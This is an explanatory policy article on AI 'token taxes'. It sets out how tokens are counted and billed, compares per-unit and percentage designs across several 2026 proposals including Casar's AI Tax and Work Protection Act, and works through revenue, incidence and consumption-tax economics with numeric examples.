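# Is the token a workable tax base for AI?

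## What a token is and how a tax on it would work

A token tax is a tax on AI use, measured in tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text, images or other data that an AI model reads and writes, and AI companies usually bill by them. In 2026 some lawmakers, economists and company founders proposed such a tax, mostly because they expect AI to take over people's paid work, and governments get much of their revenue from taxing wages. Whether the tax can work depends a good deal on how companies count and sell tokens.

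### From a sentence to a bill

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the text reaches the model. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, gives the example "ChatGPT is great!", which becomes six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The common words "is" and "great" are single tokens that include the space before them, while the unusual name "ChatGPT" takes three. As a rule of thumb, a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, the count for the same text varies with the model and the language, and even a capital letter can change how a word splits.

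Engineers call running a trained model "inference", to distinguish it from training. The model takes in input tokens and produces output tokens. Many current models also produce reasoning tokens as they work toward an answer. OpenAI does not show these to the customer as part of the answer, but it bills them as output. It says a request can generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If a request reaches its output limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer can pay without getting a visible answer.

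Suppose a shop uses a model to answer complaints. When a customer asks for a refund, the shop's software sends the model the shop's 15,000-token returns policy, which it includes with every complaint, followed by 5,000 tokens of correspondence with this customer. The model produces 4,500 reasoning tokens and a 500-token reply, which is about 375 words. On OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, as of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Cached input, which the system has recently processed and stored, costs 40 cents per million tokens. This lower price applies to the returns policy because an earlier request already stored it.

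| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy (cached input) | 15,000 | $0.40 | $0.006 |
| Correspondence (input) | 5,000 | $8.00 | $0.040 |
| Reasoning (billed as output) | 4,500 | $40.00 | $0.180 |
| Visible reply (output) | 500 | $40.00 | $0.020 |
| Total | 25,000 | | $0.246 |

The shop pays about 25 cents, and nearly three-quarters of that is for tokens it never sees. The returns policy makes up 60% of the tokens but about 2% of the bill.

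Real bills are more complicated. Storing the policy costs $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes, or $20 for 12 hours. OpenAI sells the same model's output at $20 per million tokens in a half-price tier and $120 in its fastest tier, and adds 10% for customers who want their data processed in a particular region. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $8 for input and $40 for output for the company's top public model, but 20 cents for cached input. On Anthropic's September 2026 rate card, tokens for a single model, Claude Mythos 5.1, have twenty different prices, from 12.5 cents per million for cached input in delayed batches to $55 for output that Anthropic guarantees to produce inside the United States. Some services are not priced by the token. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for live voice conversation and $10 per thousand web searches, plus the charge for the tokens the searches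 bring in.

### AI without a token price

Many people use AI every day without seeing a price per token. They use a free version with limits, or they pay a flat monthly subscription. Employers often buy a subscription, or seat, for each employee. Some sellers issue credits, which customers buy in advance and the seller converts into usage at a rate it sets. Other companies build a model into a product such as an accounting program or a photo editor and charge one price for the whole product. Companies can sell the same model in several of these ways. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 by the token, through five kinds of subscription plan, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

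In all these cases the seller can still count the tokens, but they have no separate price. If a student on a free plan uses a million tokens in a month, a tax on the number of tokens is due even though no money changed hands, while a tax on the price of tokens raises nothing. With a subscription, somebody has to decide how much of the monthly fee paid for tokens. Which products have token prices also changes over time. OpenAI now lists token rates for use inside ChatGPT, including $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Pro.

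### What a tax would add

Every tax has a base, the thing or amount to which the law applies a rate. The base of a per-unit tax on tokens is the number of tokens, and the base of a percentage tax (economists say "ad valorem") is their price. Forty requests like the shop's total exactly a million tokens and cost $9.84. A per-unit tax of 50 cents per million tokens would raise that bill to $10.34, and a 3% tax would raise it to $10.14.

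The two taxes are similar for this purchase but differ widely for others. A million cached input tokens from the same model cost 40 cents, so the 50-cent per-unit tax more than doubles the price, while the percentage tax adds about a penny. A million output tokens cost $40, so the per-unit tax adds only 1.25%, while the percentage tax adds $1.20. Prices vary just as widely between models. OpenAI sells a million output tokens from its small model GPT-6 Luna for as little as 25 cents, and the per-unit tax would triple that price. A per-unit tax therefore raises the price of the cheapest AI by the largest percentage. A percentage tax raises all prices by the same proportion, but it can't be calculated without a real price.

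People use "token tax" for both a percentage tax and a per-unit tax. In *Position* (2026), Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez mean a percentage. At 10%, a provider whose tokens cost $1 owes the government 10 cents. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, meant a tax of "a fraction of a cent" on each unit of data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). He did not say what fraction. If the unit is a token, even a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, two and a half times what GPT-6.2 Astra's output costs.

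Whether a purchase is taxed could also depend on who is buying. The shop's purchase is business use because the shop buys AI to produce something else for sale. If the customer had paid for a million tokens to help with her own letters, that would be final consumption, even if the model, the tokens and the price were identical. Two proposals with the same name treat these purchases differently. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, while Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg that his tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use" and would leave consumers out.

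The law can decide who sends in a tax, but it has much less control over who bears it. Pass-through is the share of a tax that reaches buyers as a higher price. Suppose OpenAI legally owes the 3% tax on the shop's purchase, about 30 cents. If OpenAI raises its price by the full 30 cents, pass-through is complete and the shop bears the tax. If it raises the price by 15 cents, the two split it. Payroll tax is the standard example. US employers and employees split most of it by law, but employers pass their part on to workers through lower wages, according to research cited in *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington think tank. Pass-through for a token tax is unknown, and Irwin and colleagues list it among the things economists still need to model.

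### Why governments want a new base

Suppose the shop used to employ a clerk to answer complaints, and now buys tokens instead. The Treasury loses the income and payroll taxes on the clerk's wage. The United States has no federal sales tax or value-added tax, so the token purchase itself brings in nothing. The AI company owes tax on any profit it makes.

The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that the revenue at stake, tax on labor, makes up about three-quarters of federal tax revenue. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic.) Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total and individual income taxes about 49%. Roughly a fifth of the income tax falls on business and investment income, so the part that falls on labor is about 39% of the total. Adding payroll taxes brings the labor share to 75%. This counts tax on retirement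 income as tax on labor, which is reasonable if a pension is deferred pay but makes the figure a little high.

Newer figures give almost the same result. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), published in February, the Congressional Budget Office projected total revenue of $5.6 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year, including $2.75 trillion from individual income taxes, $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes and $404 billion from corporate income taxes. Applying Korinek and Lockwood's method to those figures puts labor's share at about 72%. Other rich countries also rely on taxing labor, to varying degrees. In Canada, for instance, income tax makes up about 46% of tax revenue, according to Bloomberg Government.

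The tax base does not seem to be shrinking so far. *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (The Fiscal Times, 2026) reports that income and payroll tax receipts rose in the first nine months of the fiscal year, and CBO projects that wages and salaries will stay at about 42% of GDP through 2036. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that governments should leave the tax base alone because it expects most displaced workers to move into new jobs, as workers did in earlier waves of technology (ITIF, 2026). A report by the nonprofit Windfall Trust, cited by Bloomberg Government, projects a 15% fall in tax revenue in developed countries in its worst case. Korinek and Lockwood admit that the speed and extent of the change are uncertain, but they worry that revenue would fall just as more people needed retraining and support. On present evidence, a token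 tax looks more like insurance against a future fall in revenue than a fix for an existing one.

### What a workable base needs

Wages are a convenient tax base because people know roughly what a wage is, and employers report wages and withhold the tax. Any replacement, whether tokens, AI sales, computing power or profits, has to be reasonably easy to define, report and collect tax on.

To tax tokens, the law has to define them. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that it can, and told Bloomberg that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." He is too pessimistic in one way, because AI companies already identify tokens well enough to bill for them every day. But each family of models has its own tokenizer, so one company's token is not quite the same as another's.

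Somebody also has to measure the tax base and collect the tax at a tolerable cost. Tokens look promising here because providers already meter each request. But Irwin and colleagues point out that only the provider has full access to what happens between prompt and answer, so it can overstate the count and inflate a customer's bill. A token tax would give the provider a reason to understate the count to the tax office.

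A good tax base is hard to avoid. The shop might avoid a token tax by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and running it on its own computer instead of buying tokens. It might also buy from a seller abroad. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that as labor matters less to the economy, governments should give more weight to ease of evasion when choosing what to tax. They suggest taxing easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods that are easily sold on the black market.

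Governments also need to know roughly how much money a tax will raise, and tariff revenue has recently proved hard to predict. In February CBO expected $418 billion in customs duties for fiscal 2026. The Supreme Court then threw out a large part of the tariffs, the government paid back $145 billion, and the year ended with about $173 billion in net tariff income, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Revenue from taxing profits is not very steady either. Corporate income tax receipts fell by 24% over the first nine months of the same year, as The Fiscal Times reported. For a token tax, the unknowns are how fast prices will change and how many tokens people will use.

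Finally, a tax should do little harm for each dollar it raises. Suppose the shop's million tokens are worth $10 to it. Without a tax they cost $9.84, so the shop buys them and comes out 16 cents ahead. With a per-unit tax of 50 cents, passed on in full, they cost $10.34 and the shop doesn't buy them. The Treasury collects nothing from the shop, and the shop loses its 16-cent gain. Economists call this deadweight loss. Nearly every tax causes some, and nobody yet has a good estimate of how much a token tax would cause. Korinek and Lockwood expect the damage to be worse when the tax falls on business use, because it discourages companies from adopting tools that would make them more productive.

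## The case for taxing tokens

Supporters of a token tax usually start with the fact that companies already bill for tokens. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, points out in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that AI companies track usage because they have to know what to charge their largest customers. A government could apply its tax to those existing usage counts. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, assumes in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* that the leading AI companies would collect the tax along with their usual charges.

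Some other ways of taxing automation need information that is much harder to get. Somebody has to decide why each worker lost their job in order to tax layoffs caused by automation, or which machines count as automation in order to deny companies a tax deduction for them. Irwin and colleagues rate both approaches as hard to audit and a token tax as easy, although they also say two of the three stages of their own audit scheme are unsolved problems. A token tax avoids the question of who lost a job and why, because it applies to AI use in general.

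### Revenue that grows with AI

Casar's main argument is that if companies use more AI and lay off more people, revenue from the tax rises just as more people need help. Corporate income tax is less reliable because an employer can replace a worker years before the AI company that sold it the tokens makes a profit, and until then the AI company may owe no corporate income tax. A token tax would bring in money from the first sale. In an August 2026 New York Times interview, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar added that corporate profits "could be related or unrelated to the AI itself."

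This assumes that AI use and job loss rise together, and they may not. An employee who uses a model to do her own job better also buys tokens. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that AI has so far made employees more productive rather than replacing them. Some evidence supports Casar. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reported that users were increasingly handing whole tasks to the company's models instead of working with the models on them, though a person who delegates a task may still have a job.

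The sums are also small next to the taxes on a wage. Suppose the clerk who used to answer the shop's complaints earned $40,000 a year and dealt with 80 complaints a day, or 20,000 a year. Social Security and Medicare taxes on that wage, counting both the employer's and the employee's share, come to 15.3%, or $6,120. At 24.6 cents a complaint, the tokens that replace the clerk cost $4,920 a year. A 3% tax on them raises $148, and a 10% tax raises $492. To replace the payroll taxes alone, the rate would have to be about 124%. (The Treasury may get some of its loss back by taxing the shop's higher profit, but it can do that without a token tax.)

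Advocates expect AI use to grow enough for a small tax to raise a lot of money. In the best-known version, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model should go to the government, which would redistribute it. He acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest. Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as he expects. At 3%, raising $1 trillion in a year would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, roughly the current annual output of the whole US economy.

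In *Tax the Bots*, former presidential candidate Andrew Yang endorses Amodei's idea and says the government should tax AI instead of labor. CBO projects that federal taxes on labor will raise about $4 trillion a year. A 3% tax on AI companies' revenue could replace them only if that revenue exceeded $130 trillion a year. If AI sales keep growing, a token tax at the proposed rates could pay for a large program for displaced workers, but it could not replace taxes on wages. Similarly, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption but perhaps not to raise enough to deal with the national debt.

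### Taxing AI where people use it

Most companies that make the leading models are American or Chinese. If a government in Greece or Argentina wants revenue from AI, raising its corporate tax won't help much, because the profits arise elsewhere and AI companies can move their computing to low-tax countries. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax solves this problem because the country where a user is billed collects the tax, wherever the provider's servers are. They consider this one of the tax's two main advantages, along with enforcement, because countries with no AI companies of their own would get a share of the revenue.

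Ben Ansell, an Oxford professor, is more cautious in recommending an AI token tax in *Taxing times*, which he wrote for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank close to Prime Minister Andy Burnham's team. Britain is the sort of country that Irwin and colleagues have in mind, since it uses far more frontier AI than it sells. But Ansell thinks the tax would probably need international cooperation. He worries that if Britain acted alone, its service companies would pay a tax that foreign rivals did not, and that it would have to ask foreign AI companies to submit to continuous audits for Britain's benefit (The National, 2026).

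He also treats the tax as a longer-term measure. For the next few years he puts more weight on reforming existing taxes, for instance taxing capital gains at the same rates as income. The paper attributes almost 80% of the extra pressure on British public finances by 2075 to an aging population, so AI is not the main reason Britain needs more revenue. If the token tax fails and AI wealth becomes extremely concentrated, Ansell would consider taxing the unearned profits of AI directly.

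### Discouraging replacement or paying for it

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed taxing both AI tokens and robots in an August 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026). He wrote that an employer who hires someone pays payroll tax, while an employer who buys a robot can usually write off the cost at once. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," he concluded. Casar makes the same complaint about payroll tax. That part of the argument holds, because there is no payroll tax on tokens. The write-off matters less than Gates implies, since employers can also deduct wages in the year they pay them.

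According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gates hopes the tax will make replacing people more expensive and provide money for those who lose their work anyway. Casar likewise says that if his tax slows the adoption of AI by big companies, that is "a feature as much as a bug," because workers would have more time to adapt.

The two aims conflict to some extent, because a tax that persuades employers to keep their workers also leads them to buy fewer tokens, and so raises less. The proposed rates are much better suited to raising revenue than to protecting jobs. The shop saves more than $35,000 a year by replacing its clerk, and an extra $148, or even $492, in tax is unlikely to change that decision. Gates seems to understand that a real change in incentives would take much more. He told Axios, in *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), that he was talking about a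 change to the tax system "greater than any in my lifetime."

### When to start

Irwin and colleagues use the early industrial revolution to answer the common objection that displaced workers have always found new jobs eventually. Between about 1790 and 1830, British output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated, a period that economic historians call Engels' pause. Hand-weavers lost their trade to power looms, and the factory jobs their grandchildren later found didn't help them much. If AI brings a pause of similar length, governments will need money to support people through it, even if new jobs eventually appear.

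The advocates disagree about when to begin. Weinberg would collect the tax now and decide later how to spend it, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs. The money would go into a fund outside the ordinary budget, reserved by law for displaced workers. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the law early but are open to phasing in the tax only once AI is transforming the economy, so that it doesn't slow adoption before then. Casar would start with a low rate and raise it if unemployment rises.

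Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, supports Rep. Greg Casar's plan as insurance. In a press release from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), she argues that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of workers, and that the country will need the money if it is right. But the tax could raise a lot even if AI put nobody out of work, because AI companies would also owe it on AI that helps people do their jobs.

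Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for money. Irwin and colleagues warn that a government living on AI revenue might do the same, which is another reason they give for passing the law early, before governments lose interest in their citizens' welfare. But a token tax is itself AI revenue, so the more a government relied on it, the less it would depend on its workers. An early law, like Weinberg's fund, might commit the revenue to citizens while they still have influence, but it wouldn't remove this problem.

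### Five proposals, one name

The advocates share most of these arguments, but they use the name "token tax" for quite different taxes. Two are per-unit taxes. In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, according to Digital Today. He would exempt open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices, and he expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. That month Tom Steyer promised in *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026) to ask California's voters to approve his tax on corporate AI use, at a fraction of a cent per unit of data. The money would go into a state wealth fund for infrastructure, housing, health care and other services.

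Cuban's rate, about one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token, is also a fraction of a cent. Steyer's description would fit equally well with a rate of a hundredth of a cent per token, which is 200 times as high.

Unlike the other advocates, Cuban wants to tax the number of tokens partly to save energy. Data centers are straining the US power grid, and he thinks a per-token tax would push AI companies to use less electricity, for example by caching input or routing simple requests to smaller models. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, replied that companies already have enough financial incentive to be efficient. He also said the tax would make foreign models more attractive and lead the government to track all AI use.

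A simpler problem with the energy argument is that some ways of saving energy don't reduce the number of tokens. Caching the shop's returns policy saves computing work, but the policy is still 15,000 tokens long. If the law counts cached tokens like any others, the shop owes the same tax with or without caching. A small model uses less electricity per token but not necessarily fewer tokens, so switching to one may not lower the tax either. A tax on the token count rewards shorter prompts and less reasoning. To reward the savings Cuban has in mind, the law would need to set lower rates for cached tokens and small models, or tax the electricity instead.

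The other three proposals are percentage taxes. Irwin and colleagues use 10% only as an example. They would set separate rates for different families of models and exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold. Weinberg suggests adding 10% to token charges and says that DuckDuckGo would be willing to pay it. He chose the figure because it is roughly what employers pay in payroll taxes. The employer's share of Social Security and Medicare tax is 7.65%, and unemployment insurance adds a varying amount. Amodei's 3% applies to an AI company's revenue from the use of its models. Despite its name, that tax doesn't require counting tokens, and it would cover monthly subscriptions as easily as token charges.

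Amodei has since become less specific. In June 2026 he wrote that a universal basic income might be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, and that governments could pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or by raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). His company says that taxes on computing power or tokens "deserve serious study."

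The table shows what each plan would charge on the million tokens that cost the shop $9.84, and on the same tokens if a customer bought them for her own letters.

| Proposal | Rate | Tax on the shop | Tax on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Under $0.50 | Under $0.50 |
| Steyer | A fraction of a cent per unit of data | Depends on the fraction and the unit | None |
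| Irwin and colleagues | A percentage of the token bill (10% in their example) | None | $0.98 |
| Amodei | About 3% of revenue from model use | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Weinberg | 10% of token charges | $0.98 | $0.98 |

Steyer exempts the customer because he wants to raise money from the companies that might use AI to cut jobs. Irwin and colleagues exempt the shop because, like Korinek and Lockwood, they don't want to tax what businesses buy to produce other things.

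That exemption is hard to reconcile with their description of the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which they define as a tax meant to restore neutrality between human and automated labor. When the shop replaces its clerk with a model, its tokens are a business purchase, so it owes nothing under their plan. The customer who asks the same model to improve her letters does owe the tax, although she was never going to hire anyone. Their version could raise money from AI, but it would do little to reduce the incentive to automate, because most of the automation they worry about happens inside businesses.

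Steyer's plan has the reverse problem. It taxes the purchases that replace workers, but consumers could still end up paying if the shop raises its prices to cover the tax.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The most developed token tax is a bill in Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044. Casar introduced it on August 6, 2026 with two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, inspired by the New Deal's Works Progress Administration, in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and building houses.

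The tax would apply to companies that develop large foundation models, sell access to them or modify them, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by PRIA, which tracks legislation. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, that can serve as the basis for many products. The shop itself would not owe the tax, which would apply whether the buyer was a business or a consumer. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, and it has a special rule for companies that run open-weight models to cut their workforce costs.

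Each company would pay either 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of what it receives for AI services plus certain transactions with related companies, whichever is higher. The related-company rule presumably stops an AI company from selling access cheaply to a sister company to lower its tax.

Leddy reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. This definition is broad enough to cover pieces of images and sound as well as text, and it doesn't depend on any one company's tokenizer. Taken literally, it could also describe a byte or a pixel. That would be a serious flaw in a per-unit tax, because the amount a company owed would depend on which unit the tax office chose. It matters less here because the bill taxes the value of the tokens, which doesn't change when the same reply is split into twice as many pieces.

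For the same reason, Casar's explanation of the two calculations isn't quite right. He told the New York Times that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token." But a company that made its tokens twice as long would presumably charge twice as much for each, so 2% of their value would stay the same. Such gaming was more of a danger in the plan he published in May, which would have measured the number of tokens and the computing power behind them. In the bill, the revenue calculation is more useful for taxing AI that companies sell in other ways, such as voice conversation by the minute. The token calculation is useful for taxing AI that companies sell for too little or give away.

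For ordinary sales the revenue calculation will nearly always be higher. The shop pays $9.84 for its million tokens. If that is also their fair market value, the token calculation gives 20 cents and the revenue calculation gives 30 cents. In general, if V is the value of the tokens and R is the money the company receives, the token calculation is higher only when

0.02 × V > 0.03 × R, or V > 1.5 × R.

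So the token calculation determines the tax only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times what it receives for its AI. That can happen if the company gives a lot of AI away or sells it at a deep discount.

The tax is annual, so a company would presumably compare its totals for the year. Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of tokens at their market value and gives none away. It owes 3% of its revenue, or $300 million. If it also gives free users tokens worth $4 billion, the token calculation comes to 2% of $14 billion, or $280 million, so it still owes $300 million. If it gives away $8 billion, the token calculation comes to $360 million, and it owes that instead. A company could therefore give away tokens worth up to half its AI revenue without paying more tax.

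The rule would matter most to companies that make their money from something other than selling tokens. A search company that uses its own model to write answers above its free search results might process tokens worth billions and receive almost nothing for them directly. Whether the first calculation would cover those tokens depends on its exact wording. PRIA describes it as covering the tokens that a company processes, which would include them, but the office of Rep. Greg Casar describes it as covering the tokens that companies sell, which might not.

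Somebody also has to decide what free tokens are worth. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses tokens that would cost $50 at the provider's list price. If their fair market value is $50, the token calculation gives $1 and the revenue calculation gives 60 cents. But the provider could argue that, because millions of people buy tokens by subscription, the market value is the $20 they pay. Then the token calculation gives only 40 cents. If the tax office accepted that argument, the token calculation would rarely apply to subscriptions, and the bill would mostly be a 3% tax on AI revenue, much like Amodei's.

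The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and both rise if it goes above that. The bill measures unemployment using U-4, which counts people who are looking for work and those who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them. The break-even ratio of 1.5 holds at the starting rates, but would change if the two rates rose in different proportions.

Tying the rate to unemployment gives the program more money when more people need jobs, without another vote in Congress. But U-4 rises whatever the cause of the job losses, so a recession that began with a banking crisis would raise the tax on AI just as a wave of automation would, and at a time when businesses were already struggling. U-4 would also miss some of the damage that AI might do, because a displaced accountant who takes a warehouse job at half the pay counts as employed. The Treasury could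 suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but an ordinary recession would probably not qualify.

The tax would begin one year after the bill became law. The House referred the bill to its committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, which handles taxes. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, became its third cosponsor on August 20. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the Congress that voters elected in November.

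## The case for taxing AI sales and final consumption

On ordinary sales, Casar's bill is a tax on what customers pay AI companies, and the number of tokens hardly matters. One good reason to prefer this is that prices already reflect most differences between tokens, such as whether input is cached, so a percentage tax follows those differences without the law having to list them. Another is that AI companies already have to record their sales for their accounts and for other taxes.

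Korinek and Lockwood, the economists who estimated labor's share of federal revenue, argue that a token tax should apply only to people who buy AI for themselves, not to businesses. This would make it close to an ordinary sales tax.

### From taxing work to taxing spending

In *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood consider two stages the economy might go through. In the first, AI takes over much of people's paid work, but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, AI systems produce most of the economy's value and also use up a growing share of it, for example by building data centers and power plants. Governments now rely mainly on labor taxes, and Korinek and Lockwood expect them to rely mainly on consumption taxes in the first stage and capital taxes in the second.

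They have a formula for how much labor taxes can raise. Suppose a government taxes all wages at one rate. A higher rate takes more of each dollar, but people work less, so there are fewer dollars to tax. The rate that raises the most money is

1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

and at that rate, revenue from labor as a share of GDP is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, so 1 − α is labor's share, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to hourly take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% rise in that pay leads people to work about 5% more.

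Capital's share is now about a third. With ε at 0.5, the revenue-maximizing tax rate on wages is 75%, and it raises 50% of GDP, twice the roughly 25% that all US taxes raise now. If capital's share rose to 80%, the revenue-maximizing rate would be 91%, but it would raise only 18% of GDP. Once capital's share passed about 71%, no tax on wages could pay for a government of today's size.

Irwin and colleagues reproduce the formula in their case for a token tax, but describe it slightly wrongly as the highest possible ratio of labor tax revenue to GDP. A government could push the ratio higher by raising the tax rate further, because GDP would then fall faster than revenue, but it would collect less money. They also call ε the elasticity of the taxable labor base, whereas in the original it is the elasticity of labor supply. The base responds less than labor supply does, because hourly wages rise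 when people work less.

The formula is about shares, and Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that AI could grow the economy so much that wages rise in dollars even as labor's share shrinks. Labor's share would also have to fall a very long way. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation points out in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that labor's share of net income, which leaves out depreciation and production taxes, has stayed around 70% since 1940. Korinek and Lockwood say that labor's share has declined in recent decades, but neither account shows it anywhere near 29% yet.

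If it did happen, a consumption tax would have an advantage over a wage tax. Suppose one person earns $50,000 a year in wages and another lives on $50,000 a year from shares in AI companies. A wage tax collects nothing from the second person, while a consumption tax collects from both when they spend the money. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to taxing each at 20%, because $100 then buys only goods that cost $80 before tax.

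Unlike a tax on interest or dividends, a consumption tax with a constant rate doesn't penalize saving. Someone who earns $1,000 today pays the same rate whether she spends it now or in ten years.

A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% on everything people buy to raise as much as all current US taxes. AI subscriptions are a small part of those purchases. The argument supports taxing consumption in general, and a special tax on AI needs a further reason. For today's economy, Korinek and Lockwood themselves advise taxing most goods equally. They think different rates will make more sense as labor's role shrinks. One reason they give, that digital services are easy to monitor, favors taxing AI more heavily.

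Another of their considerations favors taxing AI less. A tax on all goods makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing dishes by hand untaxed, so it pushes people toward doing chores themselves. They suggest correcting for this by putting higher taxes on goods used in time-consuming activities. Paying an AI model to prepare a tax return instead of spending a Sunday on it is much like buying a dishwasher. By that reasoning, AI that saves time at home should have a lower tax rate than goods such as camping equipment.

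Korinek and Lockwood do not insist on one way of measuring consumers' AI use, and would accept a fee per thousand words or images. But if the aim is to tax similar purchases equally, a percentage of the price works better, because a per-unit tax is the largest share of the price for the cheapest models.

In the second stage, consumption taxes stop working because an AI system that reinvests nearly everything it produces buys very little that they cover. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI that owns all the capital in the economy, with people living entirely on the tax it pays. They compare the government's problem to a harvest, because a high tax gives people more to consume this year but leaves less capital to grow for later years. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax takes about 4% of the AI's capital each year, which is the rate at which people discount the future. The best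 tax is about 11% if capital grows by 20% a year before the tax and the model uses a different but standard assumption about how people trade present for future consumption.

### Why businesses would be exempt

The argument for exempting businesses comes from a theorem that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They proved that, under certain conditions, a government should raise revenue without distorting how firms produce things.

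Suppose the shop can answer a batch of complaints with $100 worth of tokens, or equally well with an older program that costs $102. Without a tax, it buys the tokens. A 3% tax on business AI raises their price to $103, so the shop switches to the older program. The economy now uses $2 more in resources to produce the same replies, and the Treasury collects nothing. If the government had instead taxed the shop's customers on their purchases, the shop would have kept using tokens and the Treasury would have collected revenue. Diamond and Mirrlees showed more generally that if taxes make firms produce wastefully, the government can find another set of taxes, on what people buy and sell, that leaves everyone at least as well off.

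The theorem assumes that the government can set any tax it likes on each thing people buy or sell, including their labor. It also assumes that no firm is big enough to influence prices, that the government taxes away any profit above the normal return on investment, and that production doesn't harm bystanders, for example through pollution. AI doesn't fit these assumptions very well. A few companies sell the best models, governments tax only part of their profits, and the United States has no general federal tax on consumption.

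The theorem is a reason for caution about taxing business AI, but it has exceptions. Korinek and Lockwood report one from Korinek's work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. If redistributing income is costly, a tax that steers companies away from replacing workers can be worthwhile, at least until labor has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes another. In its model, taxing AI becomes optimal once office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs.

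### How a tax builds up

Another problem with taxing every sale of AI is that products often pass through several companies. Suppose a model company sells $100 worth of tokens to a company that uses them to build a math tutor. The second company adds $100 of its own work and sells the tutor for $200 to a test-preparation service, which adds another $100 and sells lessons to families for $300. The table compares a 3% tax on each of these sales with a 3% value-added tax (VAT), assuming every company passes the tax on in full.

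| Seller | Price without tax | 3% tax on every sale | VAT charged | Credit for VAT paid | VAT sent to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | $100 | $3.00 | $3 | $0 | $3 |
| Tutor company | $200 | $6.09 | $6 | $3 | $3 |
| Test-preparation service | $300 | $9.27 | $9 | $6 | $3 |
| Total | | $18.36 | | | $9 |

When every sale is taxed at 3%, the families pay $318.36, which is 6.1% more than they would without the tax. Each company pays tax again on its suppliers' work, and on the tax included in its suppliers' prices. The Tax Foundation calls this "tax pyramiding". The original tokens are taxed in three sales, so their effective tax rate is 9.3%.

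A company that did all three jobs itself would owe only $9 in tax. A tax on every sale therefore gives a large AI company that sells its own math tutor an advantage over three independent companies, even if it is no better at the job. Casar's bill could have this effect because it applies to companies that develop, modify, or sell access to foundation models.

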